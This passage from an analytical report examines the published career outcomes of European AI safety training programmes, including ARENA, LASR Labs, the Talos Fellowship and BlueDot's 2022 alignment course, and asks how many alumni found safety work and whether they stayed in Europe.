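The camp's recent publications contain no new count of alumni. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) mentions that some projects helped members move into full-time AI safety work but gives no number. Ellen again describes a record of jobs and new organisations in the appeal for the twelfth camp, and links to a list of participants' work.

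### What counts as a European alumnus

Participants in the first three camps can clearly be called European alumni because they all travelled to Europe to take part. Nobody in Arb's traced group did, so data on the programme's most closely studied alumni are weak evidence about people who trained in Europe.

For an online camp, one could instead count people who lived in Europe when they took part, or people who work there now, and these groups may be quite different. At the tenth camp, one project had separate teams in the US and Europe, and members of another spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco. Someone on the second project who later took a job in Berkeley would add to the Bay Area total even though they hadn't moved there from Europe.

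The planned move to Brussels presents the same difficulty. A recent law graduate joined the ninth camp to work on a way for AI developers to disclose their training data under EU law, and later commented on Ellen's appeal that they would soon move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology. This is a clear case of an alumnus entering European policy, but they didn't mention in the comment where they were moving from.

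Arb did not report where any of the 101 people lived before or after the camp, so its figures cannot show how many Europeans left for London or California. The organisers could probably find out for more recent camps. For the tenth, they introduced applicants who asked to others living nearby, so they already knew roughly where some applicants lived.

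## ARENA and LASR Labs: technical programmes based in London

ARENA and LASR Labs bring all their participants to London, whereas AI Safety Camp's can now join from anywhere. Both programmes run at LISA, where participants have lunch with researchers from organisations that might later hire them. If training in a city makes people more likely to settle there, the effect should be easiest to find among these two programmes' alumni. ARENA has published a detailed report on each course from ARENA 4.0 to 8.0, each based on a survey from the last day. LASR has published a placement rate of 90% but has explained almost nothing about how it calculated that figure.

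### Learning the tools, then writing a paper

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming that technical AI safety research requires. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). They work through exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. In the last week they do their own small project, hear careers talks and can meet alumni who work in AI safety.

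The course now lasts five weeks, but the second one took six, according to ARENA, and the third took four and had only 11 participants. Since ARENA 4.0 in autumn 2024, each course has had about 30 people. ARENA pays for their travel and accommodation but gives them no stipend.

ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications, and 27 people started. ARENA selects partly for programming skill and partly for how likely applicants are to work on safety, because the course also prepares people for other AI work. It doesn't consider itself an entry-level programme.

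LASR participants spend most of their 13 weeks writing a paper in a small team under an experienced researcher. Joe Hardie, co-director of Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR, told Gaspar that a recent round drew about 500 applications, and that participants typically understand AI safety well and are already fairly motivated by it. They have included undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in physics or chemistry who had never worked directly on safety. LASR recommends the programme to applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year.

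### ARENA 8.0: six jobs that came before the course

ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. All 26 people who finished it answered ARENA's survey on the last day, and described their career plans as follows:

- Six had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety that would start within four months.
- Six were in at least one hiring process for an AI safety role.
- Eight were applying for such roles.
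- Five planned to apply in the future.
- One planned to work in an adjacent field, where AI safety and biosecurity meet.

Six of 26 people have jobs, but all six had their offers before ARENA 8.0 began, according to a footnote in the report. We therefore can't use the figure to judge whether the course helps anyone find work.

Several participants already had jobs lined up when they arrived, which isn't evidence that the course failed. They may have wanted to prepare for those jobs, which ARENA gave as the main reason people with offers had joined an earlier cohort. The course may help them do their jobs better, although a count of jobs can't measure that. They may also have joined because it is easier to spend five weeks on an unpaid course between commitments.

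On the last day, it was too early to know whether the course had changed the other 20 people's job prospects. The share of the cohort with jobs would stay at 23% if none of them later found work in AI safety, and would rise to 96% if all of them did except the person who chose the adjacent field.

Two of the six people in hiring processes said they got into them directly through being at LISA during the course. This is better evidence of an effect than the six jobs. ARENA overstates it by calling the two "counterfactual placements", because neither person had an offer yet and either might have found a similar job by another route.

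A last-day survey reaches everyone and can also record changes in what people think. Participants' self-rated confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from an average of 7.4 out of 10 at the start of ARENA 8.0 to 8.7 at the end. Eighteen said their career goals had shifted at least partly, including four who called the change significant.

Participants also estimated that the four weeks of taught material would have taken them 9.6 weeks to learn on their own, so the course saved them between five and six weeks by that estimate. One participant said the main benefit for them was not the time saved but having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

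Participants gave these answers at the end of an intense month with new friends, in an office they rated 9.4 out of 10. Their confidence may well have lasted, but it may also have faded after a few rejections. ARENA describes the job market in technical AI safety as highly competitive.

### The four earlier cohorts

ARENA asked similar questions at the end of the previous four courses, so the cohorts can be compared, though the data has a few gaps.

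| Course | Participants | Confirmed full-time roles | In hiring processes | Applying or planning to apply | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | No separate count | 24 | 5; two of the 33 had become less certain about the field |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 8, mostly from before the course | No separate count | 13 applying, 6 planning to | 1 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4 | At least 2 | 15 applying, 8 planning to | 1 with a part-time role |
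| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | None reported | 4 | 14 applying, 11 planning to | 1 working part-time, apparently also among the 11 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 6, all from before the course | 6 | 8 applying, 5 planning to | 1 choosing an adjacent field |

The categories overlap slightly. After ARENA 6.0, for example, one of the four people with a confirmed role was also applying or planning to apply for others. The term "full-time role" is also broad, since the eight offers after ARENA 5.0 included doctoral places.

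Across the five courses, 22 of 143 participants had confirmed roles on the last day. At least half of those roles predated the course, including all six in ARENA 8.0 and most of the eight in ARENA 5.0. ARENA describes the four roles after ARENA 6.0 as offers to start or continue full-time work, so some of those people may have been returning to their existing jobs.

The number of roles confirmed by the last day of a course seems to depend mostly on whom ARENA admits. ARENA 5.0 and 8.0 each took eight people who already worked in AI safety or had come from a fellowship, and these two cohorts had the most confirmed roles. ARENA 7.0 took three such people and reported no confirmed roles, although ARENA considered it arguably the most successful course of its 2025 grant period and participants gave it 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment. ARENA 6.0 fits the pattern less well, since it began with one alignment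 researcher and ended with four confirmed roles. Four cohorts are too few to prove much, but ARENA 7.0 suggests that last-day job counts are a poor measure of how well a course went.

A commenter on the ARENA 4.0 report wondered how four participants had got through entire hiring processes in a few weeks, and whether their employers were also at LISA. ARENA didn't state in the report when the four received their offers. Given what happened in later cohorts, some may well have had them before they arrived.

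ARENA 4.0 is also the only one of these courses for which ARENA counted participants who left less certain that AI safety was right for them. There were two. In a reply to another comment, ARENA described them as "updating against" working in AI safety and called this a low attrition rate. But they may not have decided to leave the field, and could still have been among the 24 people applying or planning to apply, so there isn't enough information to count them as working outside AI safety.

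ARENA considers it a good outcome when someone learns at fairly low cost that the work doesn't suit them. The commenter objected that a hackathon is a much cheaper way to find out than five weeks with all expenses paid. Another commenter cited a grant of £245,895 for the course, or about £7,450 per participant. Given that cost, it would be useful to know what the two people did next.

### No follow-up after the last day

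The same is true of most ARENA alumni. On the last day of their courses, about 104 of the 143 participants were applying for AI safety roles or planning to. Some will have found one within weeks, and others may have returned to their old jobs or gone into general AI development, which the course had also prepared them for. ARENA does not appear to have published a follow-up survey of any cohort, although the ARENA 4.0 participants finished more than two years ago.

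In its report on ARENA 8.0, ARENA expected to know more in the coming months, as applicants heard back from employers. Asking them again would take little work. MATS, for example, surveyed and interviewed its fellows about five months after its 2024 extension phase. ARENA could also look up 143 public profiles in a few days, and it is already in touch with alumni who return to advise new participants.

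In its call for ARENA 9.0, scheduled for October and November 2026, ARENA says that alumni have gone on to be engineers at Apollo Research, UK AISI and METR, which tests advanced models, and that others have started their own organisations. It gives no numbers. It also lists alumni who went on to further training at MATS, LASR and Pivotal.

### LASR's 90%

LASR's advertisements didn't always include a percentage. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, invited applications in October 2024 and named only OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities and the UK institute as employers of alumni. LASR Labs added Apollo and Open Philanthropy in its call for summer 2025, still without a percentage. The 90% appears in its calls for summer 2026 and for the programme that starts in January 2027. The later call also names Geodesic Research, a safety research group, and the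 EU office that oversees the AI Act.

None of these notices gives the number of alumni, but it can be roughly estimated. LASR had five teams in 2023 and five papers in 2024, and had finished two more cohorts by the time it first published the figure. If all four cohorts had five teams of three or four people, there were 60 to 80 alumni. The remaining 10% would then be six to eight people, so a few borderline cases could change the rate noticeably.

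The figure is also undated. It was 90% in both 2026 calls, although the winter cohort had finished between them. Those alumni may have done about as well as their predecessors, or LASR may not have recounted. The phrase "have gone on to work" would also cover somebody who spent six months in AI safety and then left.

LASR doesn't define what counts as AI safety work. Its calls give the 90% figure for "AI safety/security", but Nawab (2026), advertising the programme on a mailing list for women in machine learning, gave it for "AI safety" alone. The broader phrase could include someone who protects an AI company's systems from hackers, or the ARENA participant who chose biosecurity.

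PhD students probably matter most in interpreting the 90% figure. LASR Labs adds that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing AI safety research in PhD programmes. It's unclear whether the 90% includes these alumni, but it presumably includes at least some of them, because the remaining six to eight people are too few to be "many". Including them is reasonable for counting people who do safety research, but it would be misleading for measuring how many found jobs, especially since LASR accepts people who are partway through a PhD and may simply return to it.

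Suppose LASR has 70 alumni and counts 63 of them, or 90%. If 14 of those 63 are PhD students and seven are on further fellowships, only 42 have jobs, and the rate falls to 60%. These numbers are invented, but nothing LASR has published rules them out.

Even a well-documented 90% wouldn't show how much LASR had helped, because many participants might have found a job anyway. The programme picks a small group from hundreds of applicants, most of whom already want to work in AI safety and all of whom have to pass a coding test. A paper and a reference from a respected supervisor could still make a difference, and comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff would help to show how much.

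### Where the named employers are

LASR does not list the cities where its alumni work, so the best available guide is the head offices of the six employers. Four are in Europe (UK AISI and Apollo in London, Geodesic in Cambridge, and the EU office in Brussels) and two are in San Francisco (OpenAI and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy). However, each employer may have only one LASR alumnus, and OpenAI also has an office in London.

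| Destination | ARENA | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|
| London | UK AISI and Apollo; no count | UK AISI and Apollo; no count |
| The Bay Area | METR, in Berkeley; no count | OpenAI and Coefficient Giving, if the jobs are at head office |
| European academia | Some doctoral places after ARENA 5.0; no count or country | "Many" doing PhDs or still with their supervisors; no count or country |
| European policy | No employer named | The EU office in Brussels; no count |
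| A newly founded organisation | Some founders; no count or names | None mentioned |
| Work outside AI safety | One person planned to work in an adjacent field after ARENA 8.0; no later count | Up to 10%, by implication |

Geodesic is missing from the table because a technical researcher there would fall under none of the six headings.

### Does training in London keep people there?

The most direct evidence comes from ARENA participants who traced a job opportunity to the course. Two people did so in ARENA 8.0 and one in ARENA 7.0, and ARENA reported that ARENA 6.0 led to at least two hiring processes and a part-time role. That makes at least five hiring processes among 82 participants, or about 6%. Participants may not have known about every introduction that would later prove useful, so the true share could be higher. ARENA didn't report the employers' names or locations, or whether anyone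 got the job.

Participants describe making local contacts. One person in ARENA 4.0 valued the chance to build a network in London, and another in ARENA 6.0 felt that the course had given them a way into the British interpretability community. LASR participants work closely for three months with people who may be able to hire them. LASR Labs names nine current and former supervisors in its latest call, of whom three are from UK AISI and one is from Apollo, the first two employers on its list of places where alumni work. Working with these supervisors probably had some effect on where people applied.

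But this is an inference from whom people meet. Nobody has published how many alumni stayed in London, and the number would be hard to interpret without knowing where they had lived before. For example, one ARENA 5.0 participant had done her PhD at University College London, and came back to ARENA a few months after the programme to give a guest talk as a researcher at Google DeepMind. If that job is in London, she counts as an alumna who settled there, though she may never have considered leaving. ARENA 8.0 drew people from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, but ARENA didn't report how many came from each.

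Visa rules may make it harder for participants to stay in London. LASR Labs uses the Government Authorised Exchange scheme for participants who need a visa, but the scheme is for temporary placements. To remain afterwards, they would normally need an employer willing to sponsor them, which is easier for a large organisation than for a start-up with three staff. Visas also affect who comes. ARENA 5.0 had fewer participants than ARENA wanted, partly because of visa problems.

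Both programmes could learn a lot by recording where people live when they apply and again a year after they finish. After both ARENA 5.0 and ARENA 6.0, ARENA invited anyone interested to run its curriculum in the Bay Area. If someone did, ARENA could also test how much the city where people train affects where they end up. Californians would be more likely to apply to the Bay Area course, so simply comparing its alumni with London's wouldn't isolate the effect of location. But ARENA could randomly assign some applicants from other countries to each course, if they were willing to attend either.

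## The Talos Fellowship: training for European AI policy jobs

The Talos Fellowship pays for some of its participants to work at a European policy organisation for several months, in the hope that this organisation or a similar one will then hire them. ARENA and LASR leave their alumni to find jobs themselves. Talos should therefore be the programme most likely to keep its alumni in Europe.

Training for Good launched the Talos Fellowship in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and spun it off in 2024 as Talos Network. According to Talos Network (2024), applications rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 cohort. Talos planned to take 35–40 people across two cohorts that year, so the spring cohort had room for roughly one applicant in fifty.

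### From a reading group to a desk in Brussels

The spring 2026 course ran online from January to March. In its call for applications, Talos Network lists weekly readings on the risks of advanced AI, ways of regulating it, European digital law, industrial policy and national security, and asks each fellow to write a policy brief for publication. The cohort then spent a week in Brussels. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams recalls hearing from EU AI Office officials during an earlier cohort's week there, and attending workshops on how the EU makes policy and how to pitch a new policy.

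Fellows apply for either a placement track or a training track. Placements were due to run from April to October. Host organisations can interview candidates before accepting them, and anyone who doesn't find a host moves to the training track. Both groups count as alumni, so one may have done eight weeks of reading and a week of meetings, while another has also spent six months writing policy papers at a think tank.

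Training for Good reported that of the 12 fellows in the first cohort, in 2022, six were on placements at think tanks, four had received help applying to the European Commission and other employers, and two were pursuing other goals. Elsewhere in the same post, it counts seven placements. These figures cover only what fellows did straight after the training, and Talos doesn't appear to have published a similar breakdown for any later cohort.

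Talos Network's fundraising post for 2026 lists 13 host organisations. Twelve are think tanks or other non-profits, and the other is the AI policy arm of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. None is a ministry or an EU institution, although Talos considers government placements arguably the most valuable. Talos says some public bodies are reluctant or unable to take staff funded entirely by one American donor, and most of its money has come from one such donor, Coefficient Giving. It was asking other donors for €200,000, partly to get around this problem.

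### What the 70% leaves out

Talos reports its main result in the same post: 58 of 83 alumni (70%) from 2022 to 2025 had moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". Talos doesn't explain how it chose the 83 people, how it classified their roles, whether a current placement counts as a role, or what the other 25 do.

The denominator of 83 is puzzling because Talos mentions an alumni network of over 100 people in the same post. It had 66 graduates in late 2024, and the two cohorts planned for 2025 would have brought the total to between 101 and 106, so the 83 seem to leave out about one cohort. Talos may have excluded its newest fellows because they were still on placements, which would be sensible. But 83 could also be the number of alumni whose current jobs Talos knew. In that case, the rate among all alumni could be below 58% if none of the others worked in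 the field.

Placements could also make a large difference to the rate. Every ten people whom Talos counted while they were on a placement would add 12 percentage points. An employer's staff page may not show who is on a placement. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, took three Talos fellows in October 2025 and gives one of them the title "Foresight Analyst" on its staff pages. That person may have since got a permanent job there, or may have had the title from the first day of the placement.

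Some of the 25 may never have intended to change jobs. One of the two fellows with other goals in 2022 was doing a PhD at Stanford and wanted to connect research with policy. Others may be looking for work or have taken government jobs unrelated to AI.

In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network gives a newer total of 130 alumni and says that over 70% of fellows have moved into roles that directly shape AI safety policy, but it doesn't give the number of people. If the percentage applies to all 130, at least 91 people have such roles, 33 more than in the previous count. Those 33 would have to come mostly from the 47 alumni missing from that count, many of whom had only recently finished. That is possible, especially if placements count as such roles, but Talos may have reused the old percentage.

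Talos has set itself a less demanding target. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad, who worked on recruitment at Talos, gave its goals for 2030 as more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers, about half the number of graduates. Conrad may have been cautious, or may have meant only people who would not have made the move without Talos.

In 2022, Training for Good planned an external review of the fellowship, to be shared publicly by default. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* (2023), the review was meant to estimate how much the fellowship had changed participants' careers. Late in 2023, Training for Good wrote that the review was under way, that early signs were very good, and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024. Talos's fundraising posts for 2025 and 2026 don't mention the review.

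### Where alumni are known to work

Talos names employers, but its appeals and advertisements don't give the number of alumni at each employer or in each city. An outsider could try to count them from the public page listing the alumni network, which CFG's notice links to. The table divides policy jobs by type of employer because nearly all the named destinations are in policy.

| Destination | Evidence from Talos and its alumni | How much it shows |
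|---|---|---|
| European policy: EU institutions | The European Commission, including its AI Office; in 2023, some alumni were advising members of the European Parliament | Several people; no count |
| European policy: national governments | National parliaments, which Talos doesn't name; UK AISI, if the work is on policy | No count |
| European policy: Brussels think tanks | The Centre for European Policy Studies, The Future Society and CFG | Several people, some in senior roles; no count |
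| European policy: international bodies | The OECD, in Paris | At least one person, who may have been on a placement |
| London and other UK employers | UK AISI and Apollo Research in London; RAND Europe, whose head office is in Cambridge | At least one person each |
| The Bay Area | The PhD student at Stanford in 2022 | One person, whose research may not have been on AI safety |
| European academia | Mason-Williams, who was doing a doctorate | One person; no count |
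| A newly founded organisation | The Arq Foundation, the KIRA Center and CeSIA | Three organisations; no count of founders |
| Work outside AI safety | The 25 alumni without a relevant role | At most 25 of the 83 |

Talos alumni also work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. It belongs under European policy if their jobs are in policy, but it isn't a Brussels think tank. ML4Good's records also list CeSIA as an employer, so someone who attended a camp in France could be working for a Talos alumnus.

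There may be more founders than the table shows. In 2024, Talos mentioned an alumnus who had started a company working on the safety of AI chips. Talos is now testing an incubation track within the fellowship and plans a separate programme, starting in February 2027, for people who want to start AI policy organisations in Europe.

Unlike the technical programmes ARENA, LASR and AI Safety Camp, Talos lists no employer based only in California, though it chose which names to publish.

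### Why alumni might stay in Europe

The placement probably has the most direct effect. A fellow who works in Brussels for six months gets to know the people who hire for similar jobs there, and can apply for the next vacancy with relevant experience. Talos says many placements turn into full-time jobs, but doesn't say how many. It also says many of its partners have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022.

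Repeat hosting is only weak evidence of demand, because Talos pays the fellows and hosts get an extra researcher almost for free. Talos puts the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000. A host that pays a fellow's salary once Talos stops gives stronger evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has hosted fellows and employed alumni. Its *Talos Network* (2026) records that it also recommended a $129,000 grant to the programme, so although it clearly values the fellows, it isn't an impartial judge of them.

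It seems fairly safe to infer that citizenship rules also help keep alumni in Europe. Everyone who works for the European Commission must be an EU citizen, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and Talos strongly prefers applicants who are EU citizens because many important posts are open only to them. A Polish graduate who understands both AI and EU law therefore has a rare advantage in Brussels that would be much smaller in San Francisco.

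The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has created jobs that exist nowhere else. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and helps enforce the Act, had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025, according to Transformer, and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200. EUalive's *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* (2026) discusses the first steps to enforce the Act, in October 2026. More enforcement will probably mean more work for regulators and for the companies and think tanks that deal with them, though nobody has shown that Talos alumni are getting those jobs.

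However, Transformer found that recruitment at the AI Office took months, and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office recently advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that European AI experts often went to the United States for higher pay, or preferred London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. These remarks are mainly about technical experts. Policy graduates are less likely to have offers from frontier labs, so most Talos alumni may be less drawn to California.

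Even if nearly all fellows stayed in Europe, the fellowship might not be the reason. Talos looks for EU citizens who already want a career in European policy, and such people were already unlikely to move to Berkeley. Keeping talent in Europe seems to be part of the programme's motivation, since *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, a personal essay by Chiara, a member of Talos's staff, lists brain drain among the obstacles to building European expertise. A useful first check would be whether fellows who did a placement are more likely to be in Europe two years later than fellows from the same cohort who only did the training.

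### What employers think of the fellowship

For *Survey results* (2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations and asked, among other things, how people could build the skills to get hired. Several programmes came up more than once, and Talos was second on the resulting list, behind BlueDot's courses and ahead of MATS and the Cambridge ERA fellowship. In its fundraising post for 2026, Talos presents the survey as independent validation of its record and says that it ranked second in the world as a source of AI policy talent, which the survey doesn't quite show.

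Talos thus ranked second among programmes that employers recommended for learning, though this doesn't show where they find their policy staff. The ranking is still impressive for a programme that trains about 50 people a year. But 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many times respondents mentioned each programme, and with only 38 respondents, one or two mentions could separate second place from fourth. The survey also provides no evidence on whether 58 alumni have relevant jobs.

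Another part of the survey gives Talos better support. Employers had trouble finding both people with policy experience and European citizens who knew about AI. 80,000 Hours says that one to three years of policy experience is plenty to start having an impact in AI policy. A Talos placement provides up to six months, so it could give someone up to half of the lower figure.

A commenter on the fundraising post was most unsure whether fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than whoever would otherwise have got the job. Talos had not included this in its list of uncertainties about its own work. If a think tank has 200 applicants for a post and hires a Talos alumna, the runner-up may be nearly as good. In that case, the programme has changed the alumna's career but made little difference to the think tank's work.

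Talos came closest to an answer in its appeal a year earlier, when it wrote that many placements led to full-time jobs for people who might not otherwise have entered the field. That addresses what the fellows would have done otherwise, but the commenter was asking who else would have filled the posts. The nearly 1,000 applications for one cohort suggest that many other people want this kind of work, which makes a good runner-up more likely.

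The objection seems strongest for popular jobs at think tanks. It is weaker where employers can't fill their vacancies, as at the AI Office, because a job may stay vacant for several months if no Talos alumnus takes it. It is also weaker for placements that exist only because Talos pays for them. Elsewhere, an equally able runner-up might care less about catastrophic risks and spend the time on other parts of AI policy. Talos selects people who take those risks seriously, so this could be its best reply, but it would need evidence about what alumni do in their jobs.

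### The programme for senior professionals

In 2026 Talos added the Policy Leaders Programme for more experienced people. Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) describes two tracks. People with at least eight years' experience can get a 12-month placement, paid at €5,000 a month in Brussels, while those with at least twelve can train to bring AI governance into the jobs they already have. The second track will need a different measure of success, since a civil servant can start working on AI without moving into a new role.

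Talos calls its first pilot strong but hasn't published any outcomes. In its fundraising post, it said the idea that experienced people would have more impact, and sooner, was still untested. Anyone who started a year-long placement after the October 2026 summit in Brussels will still be on it in autumn 2027.

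## Student groups and introductory courses

A second-year undergraduate who joins a reading group may not apply for a job for another three years, or much longer if they do a doctorate first. By then, the students who ran the group have probably graduated, and there may be no list of who took part.

Student groups and introductory courses also involve less contact than camps or fellowships, and volunteers do much of the work. According to EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together*, volunteers led most of the discussions in AI Safety Hungary's courses, and promising participants didn't consistently get career support because staff were short of time. Two students in Budapest tried to start a university group on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They ran a course for eight people, but the group then went dormant, so it is unlikely to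 survey its alumni.

The number of participants also makes tracing them slow. The organisers of one course traced 342 participants, which would take nearly three weeks of full-time work at 20 minutes per person.

### The 2022 alignment course

Staff of EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran an introductory course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended. BlueDot, which now runs such courses, published the results in *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). The organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 people a place. Running the course cost about £440 per student.

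The course was mostly online and open to people worldwide. Most participants in the previous edition, in 2021, lived outside the UK. BlueDot doesn't report where the 342 lived, so the results for Europeans can't be separated from the rest.

BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they applied, based on application forms that asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. About two years later, it looked up all 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and in January 2024 it also sent them a survey. It counted 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety from the two sources combined. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

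BlueDot doesn't give the survey's response rate or say how it handled disagreements between profiles and survey answers. It presumably counted people with no profile and no reply as not working on AI safety, which would make the figure of 123 too low. The figure could also be too high, because the researchers looked for signs of work motivated by AI safety and could have mistaken someone who blogs about it often for someone with a job in it.

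The 342 also counts everyone who was offered a place, and nobody knows how many finished. BlueDot says it had little idea at the time who was attending, because it relied on a form that discussion leaders mostly ignored. In the 2021 edition, about 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. If the same was true in 2022, about 243 people completed the course, and the placement rate among them could be as high as 51%. But some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week, in which case the course probably had little effect on their careers.

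### Twenty people who had not planned to join

BlueDot reports that 85 of the 105 newcomers to the field had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they either intended to do something else or hadn't planned that far ahead. BlueDot believes most of these 20 wouldn't be working on AI safety without the course, though its conclusion credits the course with all 20.

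That is about 6% of the 342, close to Holton and Yagudin's estimate of 5–10% for AI Safety Camp. BlueDot's evidence is better in one respect, because participants wrote down their plans before the course. People asked two years later may not remember how interested they were. Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate their interest in AI safety, so those who expressed none were probably telling the truth.

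However, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and many people who had never taken a course became interested in AI risk soon afterwards. Some of the 20 might also have become interested without the course. BlueDot could test this by tracing the 108 applicants who weren't offered a place.

It would also help to know how many of the 342 had no interest at the start. The course may have won over half of them if there were 40, but only one in ten if there were 200.

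The course cost £440 for each of the 342, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The last figure is roughly what a grant to ARENA provided to train one participant. The comparison favours the course, though, because some of the 20 may also have needed an expensive bootcamp or fellowship before anyone would hire them.

BlueDot says the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better work in them. It bases this on their survey answers and does not estimate how much time they saved.

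### Why a career plan is not an outcome

AIS Collab Germany, a national version of the AI Safety Collab courses, reported on two rounds, in winter 2023 and summer 2024. It found that around half of participants stayed engaged throughout and about a quarter planned a long-term career in AI safety.

The completion figures come from attendance records and seem reliable. In the winter round, 118 people applied, 63 came to at least one session and 30 completed the course. In the summer round, 83 applied, 60 came at least once and 38 completed it. Across both rounds, 68 of the 123 people who came at least once (55%) completed the course. That rate excludes applicants who never attended, including 55 in the winter round.

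The second finding is much weaker because only about 18 people answered the winter survey and eight answered the summer one. A quarter of them is six or seven people, which would be about 5% of all 123 active participants if nobody else had such plans. People who stop coming to a course seem less likely to fill in its final survey, so the true share was probably well below a quarter.

The question was also fairly broad. In the winter round, "plans" included internships and theses as well as long-term career changes, and in the summer round people only had to plan to explore the possibility. A computer science student who intended to write a thesis on AI safety and then work at a bank could truthfully have said yes.

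Even a firm plan can fail for reasons outside a course's control. Every fellowship may reject the student, as ARENA rejects most of its applicants, or the student may need to earn money before a suitable job comes up. Students may also change their minds. Their survey answers, like those from ARENA's last day, may reflect temporary enthusiasm, and many students won't have to act on their plans for years.

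BlueDot has the 2022 applications and knows who was working on AI safety in 2024, so it could calculate what share of the people with tentative plans had carried them out. It has published only the number who did, 85. If it also published how many people had such plans, other organisers could make rough forecasts from their own surveys, at least for similar participants.

AIS Collab Germany recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would at least show whether people had applied for anything. Its feedback surveys were anonymous, so if the career question was on the same form, nobody can check whether a particular person did what they had planned. The report, still marked as in progress, also covers a much larger international round in spring 2025, with 236 people assigned to groups, but the fields for attendance and completion are blank.

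### EffiSciences' seminars, hackathons and talks

EffiSciences ran the bootcamps that became ML4Good and also tried several cheaper ways to interest French students in AI safety. Dana and colleagues estimated in 2023 that all its activities together had reached 700 students. They measured a different outcome for each format.

| Format | People reached | Result counted | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited university seminar, taught at three institutions | 40 | 5 looking for further training | 12.5% |
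| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 "highly involved" | 2% |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact | About 4% |
| One-day version of the seminar, held three times | 45 | None | Unknown |

These yields can't be ranked directly because they measure different levels of commitment. The talks' yield is twice the hackathons', but it counts anyone still in contact, who may only read a newsletter, while the hackathons' yield counts people who are "highly involved", meaning they work on the problem in some way. If only one of the ten people still in contact after the talks was highly involved, the talks' yield would be 0.4% on the hackathons' measure. The seminar's yield counts five students who wanted more training, which falls somewhere between the two. Two people were also going to teach the seminar the following year, and if they weren't among the five, its yield could be 17.5%.

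The bootcamps are the only other format with a count of "highly involved" people, and their yield was 44%, compared with 2% for the hackathons. The comparison is poor because people who give ten days to a camp are already much keener than average. One hackathon was also part of the assignment for a university AI course, so some students may have taken part mainly for the marks.

The formats also take different amounts of time, from perhaps an hour for a talk to ten two-hour sessions for the seminar. They may share participants too. Dana and colleagues thought the one-day course was a good filter for the bootcamps, so some of its results may appear in the bootcamps' figures. The hackathons had only three successes among 150 people, so one more or fewer would change their yield by a third.

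At EffiSciences, Dana and colleagues considered the seminar an inefficient way to get people involved, despite its 12.5% figure, but valued the credibility it gave them with universities. They thought they had spent too much on the hackathons, which cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each highly involved person. The one-day course cost €100 for food and also took time to prepare. On talks, they concluded that students seemed to need one-to-one contact before they would commit.

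CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, has more recent figures for its textbook and teaching, but they cover how many people it reaches, not their careers. CeSIA's *Impact* reports more than 1,000 students and a projected 7,300 independent readers a year.

### What local groups publish

AI Safety Hungary has published more detailed course data than any other local group. Between autumn 2023 and the end of 2024, it recorded 79 completions across four introductory rounds and one advanced course, though the same person could have completed two courses. Paid advertising brought in far more applicants but not more graduates. In autumn 2023, 38 people applied and 16 finished the introductory course. A year later, 136 applied and 14 finished.

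EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary write that most of their impact has come from helping "a small number of highly talented individuals" into full-time roles, but they don't say how many. An organiser had explained why in an earlier update, *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety*. The organiser was tracking how far the group had helped people's careers, but considered the information too sensitive and speculative to publish, even anonymously. That is a reasonable worry when only ten people finish a course and all of them know each other. The update does mention one person who got into MATS and another who joined AI Safety Camp. A later job advertisement from AI Safety Hungary lists managing the participant database and writing impact reports among the duties of a staff role, so fuller figures may follow.

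A student group founded in Oxford in 2022 attracted 65 sign-ups for its introductory course and between 24 and 73 people to each of nine talks. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reports that at least two participants in that summer's MLAB, the bootcamp that inspired ML4Good, had never come across AI safety before attending the group's events. This is good evidence that the group introduced them to the subject, but not that they went on to work in it. The founders later added that they no longer endorsed everything in the post.

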